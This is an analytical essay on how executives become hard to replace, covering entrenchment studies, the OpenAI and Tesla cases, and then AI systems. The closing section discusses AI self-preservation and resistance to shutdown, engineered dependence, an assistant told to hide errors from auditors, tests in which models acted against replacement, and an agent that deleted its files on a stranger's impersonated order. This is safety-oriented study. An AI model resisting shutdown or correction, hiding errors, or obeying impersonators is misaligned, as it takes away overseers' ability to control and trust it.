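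Taylor's own summary gives a figure of at least $200 million, far below the $1.3 billion that Knowledge at Wharton gives, which consists of $300 million in real costs to the company and $1 billion in directors' private costs. Company size probably explains most of the difference. According to Remesal, Taylor's estimate amounts to 6 per cent of a company's assets, which is $1.3 billion at a company with assets of about $22 billion and $200 million at one with about $3.3 billion. Because a few very large companies raise the average, the average large company is much bigger than the typical one, so both figures can reflect the same percentage. Taylor also gives the $200 million only as a lower bound.

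Either way, Taylor attributes most of the cost to the directors, about three-quarters on Wharton's figures. These figures average over very different companies. In the larger half of the S&P 500, the directors' private cost was close to zero, perhaps because directors of well-known companies worry more about their reputation. The private cost was also lower from 1990 onwards than in the previous two decades. The billion-dollar figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost that any particular board perceives.

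The private cost is the total cost minus the real costs, so it includes every reason for keeping a chief executive that the model leaves out. Taylor suggests that directors dislike the stress of a dismissal and the loss of an ally or a golfing friend, or that they don't care very much about shareholder value. The model cannot show which matters more. Bloxham (2011), in *Should more CEOs be fired?*, attributed the shortage of dismissals to executives' personal ties with their boards, which is only one of these explanations.

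Some of the remainder may be a real cost. Researchers can measure the cost of a change only at companies that make one, and the companies with the most to lose have the most reason to avoid it. If the measured real costs come mainly from companies that could change their chief executive fairly cheaply, the model will count some real dependence on the executive as directors' reluctance. The total may also be too high, because researchers may have counted some forced departures as voluntary, which would make boards look more reluctant than they are.

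Remesal estimated the replacement cost at 3.4 per cent of assets, or $64 million for the median company, a little over half of Taylor's percentage. Among big companies, those with fewer independent directors had replacement costs 4 per cent higher than the others. Among small companies the pattern reversed, so Remesal concluded that their costs come from something other than entrenchment in the narrow sense, such as a lack of suitable successors. Lyman found a cost about 15 per cent higher at companies whose boards had low independence. These differences are small compared with the private cost that makes up most of Taylor's total, so either loyalty to the executive is not the main component of that cost, or formal independence is a poor measure of loyalty.

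Taylor's split is based on who bears the cost of a dismissal, so it does not show who created the barrier. One director may feel loyal to the chief executive because they are friends and the executive recommended him for the board. Another may feel loyal because the two of them spent ten years leading the company through difficult times. Both directors would find a dismissal equally painful and would add the same amount to the private cost, but only in the first case might the executive have sought protection. In the second, the entrenchment is passive because the director has come to depend on the executive for something that is hard to get elsewhere.

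The real costs also reflect both passive and active entrenchment. Customers' trust usually grows out of ordinary work, whereas an executive may have negotiated a large severance payment to make dismissal expensive. Taylor's $1 billion and $300 million therefore do not correspond to active and passive entrenchment.

Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, studied companies that keep a chief executive with too little or too much talent for their current needs, to avoid the cost of switching. Nickerson estimates that cost at 20 per cent of the median company's annual earnings. Operating income averages about 12 per cent of assets in Lyman's data, so 20 per cent of it would be roughly 2.4 per cent of assets. This is not far below Remesal's figure, though the samples and the definitions of earnings may differ.

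The switching cost lowers the median company's value by 4.8 per cent, four times a simpler estimate. Most of the loss comes from companies keeping executives they would otherwise replace. If 100 companies each face a switching cost of 60 and five of them switch in a given year, those five pay 300 in total. If the other 95 keep chief executives who are worth on average 5 a year less than the best alternative, they lose 475 that year, but their accounts don't record the loss. Counting only what companies spend on changing executives will therefore understate the cost of dependence.

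### What share prices reveal when an executive dies

A sudden death removes an executive without a decision by the board, so the change in share price reflects what investors think of replacing that executive. Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, examined 53 such deaths. Share prices hardly moved on average, but the reactions varied more widely than usual, so some deaths were bad news for shareholders and others were good news. The reactions varied with whether the executive had founded the company, measures of ability and responsibility, and the cost of ending or renegotiating the employment agreement.

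Jenter and colleagues found the same pattern in 152 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1980 and 2012. The average four-day return, relative to the market, was −1.0 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 per cent, and another tenth gained at least 11 per cent. Over ordinary four-day periods at the same companies, the corresponding figures were about −6 and +6 per cent. Investors' reactions also predicted later failures. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

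To see what such a reaction can separate, let the incumbent yield $i$ a year and the successor $r$ over $T$ years, and let $C_s$ be the part of the replacement cost that shareholders bear. The company's value then changes by

$$\Delta V = T\,(r - i) - C_s.$$

The death spares the directors the decision to replace the executive, so their private reluctance no longer counts as a cost. In the earlier example, a rival would bring 40 more over five years and replacement costs 60. If shareholders bear only 20 of the 60 and the rest is the directors' discomfort, the death raises the company's value by 20. If shareholders bear all 60, because customers leave and knowledge disappears, the death lowers the value by 20. The incumbent was entrenched in the wide sense in both cases.

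The fall of 20 could also follow the death of an excellent executive who was not entrenched. If the best available successor yields 97 a year and the change costs shareholders 5, the company loses 15 in performance and 5 in replacement costs. Death studies can detect executives whom shareholders would have liked to lose, but they will miss much of the passive entrenchment that rests on real costs, because a falling price can't distinguish an executive who was costly to replace from one who was worth keeping.

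A sudden death is also more disruptive than most dismissals, because it allows no handover and gives customers no time to adjust. The fall in share price may therefore overstate what a planned replacement would have cost.

Share price rises after an executive's sudden death are easier to interpret. Salas (2010) found in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths* that prices rose 6.8 per cent when the executive had served for more than ten years and the shares had done worse than expected over the previous three years. Age or length of service alone predicted little. In Jenter and colleagues' larger sample of chief executives, both mattered. Prices fell 3.4 per cent on average after the deaths of those under 59 and rose 4.4 per cent after the deaths of those over 65. Among founders, the fall was 5.9 per cent and the rise was 7.0 per cent.

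Older executives seem to do harm mainly when they have also served for a long time. After adjusting for company characteristics, Jenter and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 per cent when the executive was over 62 and had served for more than 14 years, but a slight loss when an executive of that age had served for less. They suggest that many older executives reduce their company's value, and that boards find it hard to remove founders and those with long service but keep the others only if they are useful.

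On average, shareholders gain when long-serving executives die. Knowledge and relationships accumulate with time, so if fear of losing them were the main thing keeping these executives in place, shareholders should lose the most when they die. The company may still lose a lot when it replaces them, but investors evidently expect the successor to bring more than is lost. Something other than the harm to shareholders from losing them must therefore have mostly protected these executives. It could have been directors' loyalty, which may have grown without anyone planning it, or a founder's voting power, which is active entrenchment if the founder obtained it in order to stay.

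Overpayment of the dead executives doesn't explain much of the shareholders' gains. Jenter and colleagues found that, for the 48 deaths with usable pay data, successors were paid 21 per cent more on average, and the differences in pay were tiny compared with the value of the companies.

The evidence that dependence reflects real costs of replacement is clearest at small and newly listed companies. The smallest third lost 6.7 per cent when the chief executive died, while the largest third gained 1.6 per cent, and companies listed within the past six years lost 4.0 per cent. These executives may have been harder to replace or just better. Research on Italy that Jenter and colleagues cite comes closer to separating these explanations, because executive deaths there harmed companies only where the local labour market offered few candidates. This fits Emerson's definition, under which dependence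 falls when alternatives are easy to find.

The evidence on prepared successors is weaker. In Jenter and colleagues' study, neither how quickly a company named a successor nor whether that person came from inside had a significant effect on the share price reaction. Companies that quickly promoted an insider had somewhat worse reactions, perhaps because they hurried when the loss was most damaging. Mendoza College of Business' *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance* reports a study in which reactions to unexpected deaths grew steadily over six decades. Craig Crossland, one of the researchers, thinks companies could reduce these swings by telling investors who is next in line. Jenter and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule this out, because the time a company took to announce a successor is only a rough sign of how well it had prepared one.

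In 80 cases where a chief executive died or left after a known illness, the company's share price rose by 2.1 per cent on average when the departure was announced. Jenter and colleagues infer that many of these executives had stayed longer than shareholders wanted. They are unlikely to have planned their illness as a defence against dismissal, and directors may well have put off dismissing them out of sympathy.

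### What happens while the chief executive is in hospital

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital stays to measure how much companies rely on their chief executives, because a stay takes the executive away from work without changing who holds the job. They combined company and hospital records for 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, most of them far smaller than the companies in the American studies. Profitability and investment fell while the chief executive was ill. The effects were larger for younger executives, at growing and family-controlled companies, and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

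Because the chief executive returns to the same company after a hospital stay, a successor's quality cannot explain these results, as it can after a death. They are good evidence that companies depend on their chief executives from day to day. But they show the effect of a chief executive's absence, and a company would normally replace one it dismissed. A company may do badly for a month without its leader and recover soon after appointing a new one.

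The hospital studies also cannot distinguish dependence on a person from dependence on a position. Investment may fall because only the absent executive understands the projects, or because nobody else has the authority to approve them. A successor needs months or years to learn the projects, so a company where nobody else understands them has a reason to keep the incumbent. But the authority to approve them passes to the successor on the first day, so it does not make the incumbent harder to replace.

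## Cases where dependence and design mix

A chief executive who buys a business that only they know how to run is neither actively nor passively entrenched, because the barrier is the company's dependence but the executive created it on purpose. An executive with an inherited poison pill also fits neither term, because the barrier is a rule that the executive didn't create. The two terms combine whether a barrier works through rules or replacement cost with whether the incumbent created it in order to stay. Separating these distinctions gives four combinations.

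| How the barrier works | The incumbent created it in order to stay | Others created it, or nobody planned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules or votes | Active entrenchment: a chief executive persuades the directors to adopt a poison pill | Inherited protection: a chief executive arrives two years after the board adopted a pill |
| Replacement cost | Engineered dependence: a chief executive buys a business that no rival could run as well | Passive entrenchment: customers come to trust a chief executive who was only doing the job |

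Engineered dependence is harder to spot than a poison pill, because each step towards it can look like ordinary management. A passive barrier can also become an active one, for example when an executive uses the company's dependence on them to bargain for votes.

### Investments that suit only the incumbent

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models engineered dependence. Executives invest shareholders' money rather than their own, so they can spend it on assets that are worth more under their management than under anyone else's. To protect the executive, the investment must also be hard to undo. Hiring more workers gives little protection because a successor can dismiss them, but a successor couldn't recover most of the money spent on a specialised factory with little resale value.

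Suppose the executive invests an amount $I$. The company's value, before paying whoever runs it, is

$$V_{\text{inc}} = a_{\text{inc}}B(I) - pI, \qquad V_{\text{alt}} = a_{\text{alt}}B(I) - pI$$

under the incumbent and the best alternative manager respectively. $B(I)$ is the profit the investment yields per unit of managerial skill, and each further unit of investment adds less to it. The price of a unit of investment is $p$, and $a_{\text{inc}}$ and $a_{\text{alt}}$ measure how good the two managers are at running this kind of asset. The incumbent is better at it, so $a_{\text{inc}}$ is larger.

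By the time the board considers a replacement, the company has already spent $pI$ and can't get it back. The board therefore compares only the profits, and the gap between them is

$$(a_{\text{inc}} - a_{\text{alt}})\,B(I).$$

This gap keeps growing with $I$ even after further investment no longer pays for itself. In the model, the executive negotiates pay after making the investment and captures part of the gap, so they gain by overinvesting.

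Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway executive who can either upgrade the railway or pay the cash out as dividends. Suppose the executive's skill is 1, the best rival's is 0.8, and the executive captures a quarter of the gap.

| | Upgrade costing 100 | Upgrade costing 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit under the incumbent | 200 | 240 |
| Profit under the best rival | 160 | 192 |
| Company value before the executive's pay | 100 | 96 |
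| Gap between incumbent and rival | 40 | 48 |
| Executive's pay | 10 | 12 |
| Left for shareholders | 90 | 84 |

The larger upgrade costs another 44 and brings in only 40. Shareholders lose 6, of which 4 is waste and 2 goes to the executive. An executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares loses 0.06 on them and gains 2 in pay. Shleifer and Vishny stress that the waste can be much larger than the executive's gain.

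In the model, pay includes perks and pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates. The executive also gains job security and more freedom to set the company's strategy, because the board has more to lose from a quarrel.

It may seem odd to call this executive entrenched, because the railway really is worth more under them. A different case from the same paper makes the barrier easier to see. A chief executive with a background in marketing becomes less useful when the company needs to cut costs, so the executive buys a business with well-known brands. Suppose the old business yields 100 a year under the incumbent and would yield 108 under a cost-cutter. The brands cost 160 and yield 30 a year under the incumbent but 18 under the cost-cutter. The owners look five years ahead, and the brands would now sell for only 60. Leaving aside all other replacement costs, their options are:

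- Keep the incumbent and the brands: 5 × 130 = 650.
- Hire the cost-cutter and keep the brands: 5 × 126 = 630.
- Hire the cost-cutter and sell the brands: 5 × 108 + 60 = 600.

The owners keep the incumbent. If they could sell the brands for the 160 they paid, they would hire the cost-cutter and end up with 700. The 100 they would lose by reselling the brands is therefore part of the cost of replacing the incumbent, and the incumbent is entrenched in the wide sense.

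### Promises that leave with the executive

An executive can also create dependence through promises. Employees and suppliers often rely on unwritten promises, such as a future promotion or a long-term order. If they trust the executive but not the company to honour these promises, the company loses their goodwill when the executive leaves. Shleifer and Vishny therefore predict that executives will leave too many agreements unwritten. They mention the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left the company.

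When an executive dies suddenly, the company may keep many of the executive's relationships with customers and key staff and no longer has to reward the executive for them, so its share price can rise. If the board had dismissed the executive instead, those customers and staff might have followed them to a competitor. A rise in the share price after a death therefore doesn't prove that a dismissal would have helped shareholders. Ordinary pay is too small to explain the gains that Jenter and colleagues measured, but an executive's freedom to pursue costly projects could be worth much more than a salary.

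The model fits a good deal of evidence. Companies that announce acquisitions often fall in value, especially if they were already doing badly, while companies that sell businesses usually rise. But this may also happen because executives enjoy running large companies in industries they know. Shleifer and Vishny admit that this explanation would be extremely difficult to reject, because it can account for almost anything an executive does. It is plausible that engineered dependence exists, but these data cannot show how much of it there is.

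Purpose is just as hard to prove in a single case. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments building on an executive's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though they also protect the executive. A board may see that it depends more on its chief executive but be unable to tell whether the investment was a mistake.

### How success buys a friendlier board

An executive can use a company's dependence on them to bargain for formal protection. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can monitor a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their model, the executive's bargaining power comes from being better than the likely successors.

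*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes how a board evaluates and bargains with its chief executive. The board watches the company's results and revises its opinion of the executive. It may then dismiss the executive, or keep them and bargain over pay and board seats. Later it decides whether to spend effort on a closer look at the executive's ability, and it can still dismiss them if it doesn't like what it finds. Directors who are more independent are more likely to take that closer look.

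An executive whom the board already plans to keep can only lose from further scrutiny, so they want directors who are less inclined to monitor them. The board will concede this more readily than a pay rise. It starts with the amount of monitoring it thinks best, so a slight reduction does little harm, whereas a pay rise costs its full amount.

Suppose each friendly director is worth as much to the executive as 3 in extra pay, and that one friendly director costs the board 1, two cost 4 in total and three cost 9. The board would rather concede the first seat, which costs it 1, than pay the executive 3 more. The second seat adds 3 to the board's cost, so the board is indifferent between conceding it and paying. The third adds 5, so the board would rather pay. The bargain therefore ends with one or two friendly directors, and the executive takes anything further in money.

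An executive who is better than every available successor is not entrenched when bargaining for friendlier directors. Entrenchment begins if the executive's performance later declines and the friendlier board doesn't look closely enough to notice. The protection then no longer depends on the success that earned it. The executive may never have planned to become hard to replace, but asking for friendlier directors to avoid scrutiny is active entrenchment.

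Several studies that Adams and colleagues review found that executives with more bargaining power tend to have less independent boards. Most of these studies compared different companies, so they could not show how one board changes as its chief executive gains influence. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) followed the same companies over time, using more than 87,000 company-years of American data from 1918 to 2011. Board independence fell as chief executives stayed longer, and it fell most after strong results, as the model predicts.

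The effect was tiny, however. The independent share of the board fell by 0.14 percentage points for each year of an executive's tenure, or about one director every 70 years on a board of ten. The board's starting composition mattered far more. Companies that began with independent boards still tended to have them 30 years later.

Share price reactions to sudden deaths also fit the model badly. Graham and colleagues found that returns were about 3 per cent higher after the death of a powerful chief executive (a founder, a board chair or someone with long service) than after the death of a less powerful one. If power came only from superior ability, returns should have been lower after a powerful executive's death. They conclude that this kind of bargaining happens but is not the main influence on how boards change.

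The figure of 70 years probably understates how much friendlier boards become, because the study counts directors as independent if they have never been officers of the company and don't share the chief executive's surname. An old friend of the executive would normally qualify, so the measure misses the kind of loyalty that Coles and colleagues studied. Graham and colleagues also report that about a third of the board changes when a new chief executive arrives, which gives the newcomer an early chance to influence who joins.

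### Allies outside the company

Outside groups can also make an executive hard to replace. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment* (Cespa and Cestone, 2007) describes a weak chief executive who wins over environmental campaigners or local communities by promising to favour their interests. If a stronger manager tries to take over, these allies threaten a boycott or lobby politicians to stop the change.

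The campaigners accept a less able manager only if the concessions are large enough. Suppose the incumbent has a 50 per cent chance of finding a better project and the rival has a 60 per cent chance. Half the time, the most profitable project is also the one the campaigners prefer. With no concessions, the campaigners get what they want 25 per cent of the time under the incumbent and 30 per cent under the rival. If the incumbent promises to side with them in a fifth of the cases where their wishes conflict with profit, the 25 per cent rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 30 per cent. With any larger concession, the campaigners do better under the incumbent.

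Cespa and Cestone give two examples of takeover fights in which such groups sided with the managers. In 1997, Thyssen's managers encouraged local communities and politicians to oppose a hostile bid from Krupp-Hoesch, a rival German steelmaker, and Krupp withdrew. In 1986, environmental groups campaigned against the takeover of Pacific Lumber, an American timber company whose managers they regarded well, but the buyer succeeded.

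The model predicts that executives who are easier to remove will offer more concessions, because an executive with strong takeover defences and a loyal board doesn't need outside allies. Shleifer and Vishny similarly mention the idea that shareholders might give executives some formal protection so that they have less reason to make entrenching investments. There is some sign in Graham and colleagues' data that executives build another barrier when one becomes harder to build. After American exchanges required most directors to be independent, the link between long service and a less independent board disappeared, but long-serving executives became more likely to chair the board as well.

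### OpenAI, November 2023

Sam Altman had few formal defences as chief executive of OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the company, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him. They did so on 17 November 2023, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that had offered them jobs. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November.

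Witnesses testified about the episode in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, said he had told different people opposite things and undermined her. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her saying that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had spent months collecting evidence against Altman and played a major part in the dismissal. Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later voted for Altman's return and said he regretted the decision to remove him.

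Some people who distrusted Altman still wanted him back, which is unusually good evidence of replacement cost. Personal loyalty could explain why some employees signed the letter, but it can't easily explain this. Many employees also had a financial interest, because they held shares that they expected to sell soon at a high price, and those shares would have been worth far less if the company had collapsed.

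The dependence had probably grown without much planning, but Altman may have helped turn it into pressure on the board. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This is second-hand evidence, and the staff might have threatened to leave without any calls. If the reports are accurate, Altman was already using the company's dependence on him to get his job back.

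According to testimony, Altman had also tried to influence the board before his dismissal. Helen Toner, another director, had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes testimony that Altman misled a fellow director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. California Insider reports that former directors also contended that he kept de facto control of the board and obstructed its work. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said that he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony.

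The witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman, and Musk owns a competing AI company. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had tried to shape the board.

Even if the allegations are true, Altman's influence over the directors did not prevent his dismissal. He returned because staff threatened to leave. His return changed the board, with Toner and McCauley leaving and new directors joining. This resembles the bargain Hermalin and Weisbach describe, though it took only a few days. Altman's victory was incomplete, because Adam D'Angelo, who had supported the dismissal, stayed on the board, and Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024.

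The new directors have the same legal power as their predecessors, but they know what happened when the old board used it. Altman has said that the board's legal power to fire him did not quite work in practice, and he called this a governance failure. The trial evidence suggests that his entrenchment at OpenAI in November 2023 was mostly passive and became partly active once he was trying to win his job back.

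### Tesla, 2024 and 2025

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked for more votes before anyone had tried to dismiss him. In January 2024, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. He held about 13 per cent of the shares at the time, having sold many to help pay for the purchase of Twitter, now X.

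In September 2025, Tesla's board proposed awarding Musk up to about 424 million shares, roughly 12 per cent of the company. He would receive all of them only if Tesla met a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. The directors argued mainly that Musk would be hard to replace. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, warned shareholders in October that Tesla could lose his time and talent, and much of its value, if they rejected the award. On 6 November, shareholders approved it with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast.

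Musk could vote his own shares, which by then carried about 15 per cent of the votes, but they did not decide the result. If holders of 80 per cent of the votes took part, the award received about 60 per cent of all possible votes, including Musk's 15. Other shareholders cast 65 per cent, of which 45 went to the award, so about 69 per cent of their votes supported him. Most shareholders seem to have agreed that losing him would be costly, or at least that they shouldn't risk it.

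The extra votes would make Musk harder, but not impossible, to remove. Suppose again that holders of 80 per cent of the votes take part in a contested board election, so a challenger needs just over 40 per cent of all votes to win. If Musk holds 15 per cent, the challenger must win about 62 per cent of the other votes cast (40 of 65 percentage points). If he holds 25 per cent, the challenger must win about 73 per cent of them (40 of 55).

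Musk has given a reason beyond money for wanting the votes. In October 2025 he told investors that he didn't want to build a large force of robots at Tesla and then be ousted. He had also said that he didn't want so many votes that he couldn't be removed. He may sincerely want to keep influence over a dangerous technology, but he sought the votes partly to keep others from removing him. That makes this active entrenchment, even though the shareholders agreed to it.

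It is harder to say who created the dependence behind the bargain. Much of it probably came from Musk's record at Tesla and from investors' belief in his plans. But he also runs other companies, including an AI company, so his threat to develop products elsewhere was credible. Part of the harm from losing him would therefore have come from what he might do after leaving. Shleifer and Vishny's executive likewise gains by ensuring that a departure would be disruptive.

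The directors who warned about the harm of losing Musk were not neutral. His brother Kimbal sits on the board, and in January 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk had effectively controlled the process that set his 2018 pay award. The state's supreme court restored that award in December 2025. A board that depends on a chief executive's goodwill may exaggerate the harm of losing him. Shareholders have no independent way to measure that harm, so the vote shows that most of them accepted the board's claim without establishing that it was right.

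The 2025 award does include a condition that would modestly reduce Tesla's dependence on Musk. To earn the last two of its twelve portions, he must develop a framework for choosing his successor. The condition does not apply to the first ten portions, so he could gain most of the additional votes before he has to meet it.

### How often dependence stays unplanned

Nobody appears to have counted how often passive entrenchment remains passive. We can't estimate the rate from the OpenAI and Tesla cases, because they became famous through open struggles over control. A company that quietly keeps an executive who would be hard to replace attracts no attention, and an executive who faces no threat has little reason to build defences. Purely passive entrenchment may therefore be common among executives whose boards never seriously consider replacing them.

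Purely passive entrenchment is probably much less common once an executive who wants to stay sees a real threat. The dependence already exists, and the executive can use it with little effort by calling a few colleagues or mentioning another job. At the 2026 trial, Altman explained why he had doubted that Musk would give up control of OpenAI over time. Gold and Delouya report him saying that, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. Altman had a stake in the case, but his own return and Musk's demand for votes both fit that pattern.

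Some executives do have reasons to make themselves easier to replace. A founder who hopes the company will outlive them may train a successor, and one who is eager to retire has good reason to make the handover easy. An incumbent's incentive to resist replacement depends on whether staying makes it easier to get what they want. It does for most chief executives who enjoy the pay, the status or the work itself, so a company trying to replace such a person should not expect them to refrain from using its dependence on them.

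## What it means for an AI system to have no ambition

Unlike most chief executives, an AI system might have no reason to use other people's dependence on it to stay in place. It has no ambition if it does not care whether it continues and does nothing in order to change its chance of being removed. Here, a system "cares" about continuing if, when making choices, it ranks outcomes partly by whether it is still running. This does not imply that it has feelings.

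A system can fail this definition even if it doesn't value its existence for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such an agent may still want to survive as a means to its other goals. To meet the definition, a system must not care about survival either as an end or as a means. *Existential Indifference* (2026) builds a similar pair of conditions into a proposed design for very capable systems. Survival is not one of the system's goals, and a constraint on its reasoning prevents it from treating its own existence as something to adjust in pursuit of those goals.

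The part of the definition about action excludes systems that protect themselves because somebody told them to. Suppose a department head likes an assistant and tells it to hide its errors from the auditors so that the company will keep it. The assistant may not care whether it stays, but it is acting to avoid removal, so it doesn't meet the definition of having no ambition.

Whether an AI system has ambition depends on the purpose of its actions rather than their effects. Good work makes removal less likely, but a system may do good work simply because a user asked for it. One way to check is to make the same work increase the chance of removal and see whether the system still does it as well. Suppose an assistant keeps thorough records of a company's suppliers, and the company would struggle without them. If the assistant is just as thorough when the records are for its successor, the prospect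 of removal isn't guiding it, but if it becomes careless, that prospect probably is. Developers can run both versions hundreds of times, which no board can do with an executive, but a system may behave differently if it recognises the test.

### Goals, obedience and the wish to stop

A system with no ambition can still have goals. A chess program can search for the best move without having any goal about whether another game is played. Indifference to staying in use is harder to combine with goals that extend beyond the current task. A system whose goal is that a lender's applications be screened accurately would have no reason to resist a better successor, but it would have a reason to resist a worse one. It has no ambition only if it leaves the choice to the lender, even when the lender chooses badly.

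An obedient system may well prefer to keep running. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it when told. Thorstad wants a system that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A system that met only the first condition could still take on so much work that nobody would want to make the request. That would be engineered dependence, as with the executive who buys a business that only they can run.

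A system without ambition does not have to obey everyone. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system with no ambition could have refused the stranger, as long as it would also have refused his order to keep running.

A system that wants to be shut down also isn't indifferent to whether it continues. Unlike most executives, it prefers to be removed, and it will try to bring that about if it can.

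Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train something close to indifference into simple agents, in work that Thorstad reviews. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button that postpones shutdown. The training aims to remove any preference between shorter and longer games. One measure of success is

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L = l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L = l)$$

where $\Pr(L = l)$ is the chance that the agent's choices lead to a game of length $l$. An agent that produces two lengths equally often scores 1, and one that always produces the same length scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they got.

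A high score is not the same as having no ambition, since an agent that never touches the button, and so leaves the length of the game to others, also scores 0. Indifference can also reduce the number of coins an agent collects. Suppose one coin is within reach in a two-move game and two coins are within reach in a five-move game. An agent that always presses the button collects two, while a neutral one collects 1.5 on average. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and points out that they have no upper limit, because the longer game could contain any number of coins. People could avoid much of this loss by deciding for themselves when a system should keep running.

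### Why survival seems useful for almost any goal

If a well-known argument is right, indifference of this kind will be rare. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, although nobody had programmed it to resist. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the short version: a robot that is meant to play good chess, and plays none while it is off, should try to stay on. Bostrom extended the reasoning to almost any goal and called it instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. Thorstad breaks the argument into three steps:

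1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Bostrom's version applies to goals that extend some way into the future. He adds that a program that can copy itself may have less reason to preserve any single copy than to preserve its goals. If a model serves thousands of customers, losing one does little harm to any goals it has. The argument therefore gives it a much stronger reason to resist retraining or complete withdrawal than one customer's switch to a rival.

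Thorstad's main objection is that agents may have several goals, and survival may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Suppose a system puts a value of 10 on the work it could do if it stayed on, and resisting shutdown would succeed half the time, so resisting is worth 5 to it. It will resist if it puts a value of 3 on following its operators' wishes, but comply if that value is 8. Survival is equally useful for the work in both cases, so its usefulness alone doesn't predict what the system will do. The argument he objects to also needs a premise about which goals AI systems will have and how they will weigh them.

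Thorstad also argues that the reasoning does not establish a risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A catastrophe would set back most goals, so an agent whose actions were about to cause one would often have a reason to stop. An ordinary removal, such as a company replacing its customer-service software, doesn't prevent a catastrophe, so the old system would not have that reason to accept it. Thorstad does not dispute that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene.

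The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the argument into a theorem. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will reliably prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers the opposite. Neither result applies to an agent with no preference either way. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that this is implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people would rather comply. But in an ordinary replacement, such as when a company switches suppliers to save money, the old system has no reason to think it was doing harm, so compliance has to come from respect for the company's wishes.

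Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar result by assuming that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Suppose a patient agent faces a new situation where one action shuts it down and others lead to nine states that it can keep returning to. For every set of rewards that favours shutdown, there are nine equally likely sets that favour staying on, so the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about one in ten. Thorstad objects that modern models apply what they learned in training to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reply if training has taught the model something about shutdown requests, and he accepts that more such training might be worthwhile.

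Other critics reject less of the argument. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards particular choices but don't guarantee them. These biases include one towards preserving the agent's own desires and another towards keeping options open. *The Veto Variable* defends the idea that systems have an incentive to resist human control, but concedes that the direction of an incentive doesn't predict behaviour unless its size is known.

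If the argument fails, there is no general reason to expect capable systems to build barriers against removal, but particular systems might still do so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people may give a system the goal of preserving itself, some only because they want to talk to something more human. *Existential Indifference* suggests that current models imitate the survival instinct in the human writing they learned from. In tests, some models have acted against shutdown or replacement, but Perez cautions that the dilemmas were stylised, that the models often suspected a test and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming more broadly for relying on anecdotes and reading human traits into the systems.

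Passive entrenchment does not depend on any of this, because people can come to rely on a system that has no interest in staying.

### A system that wants to be switched off

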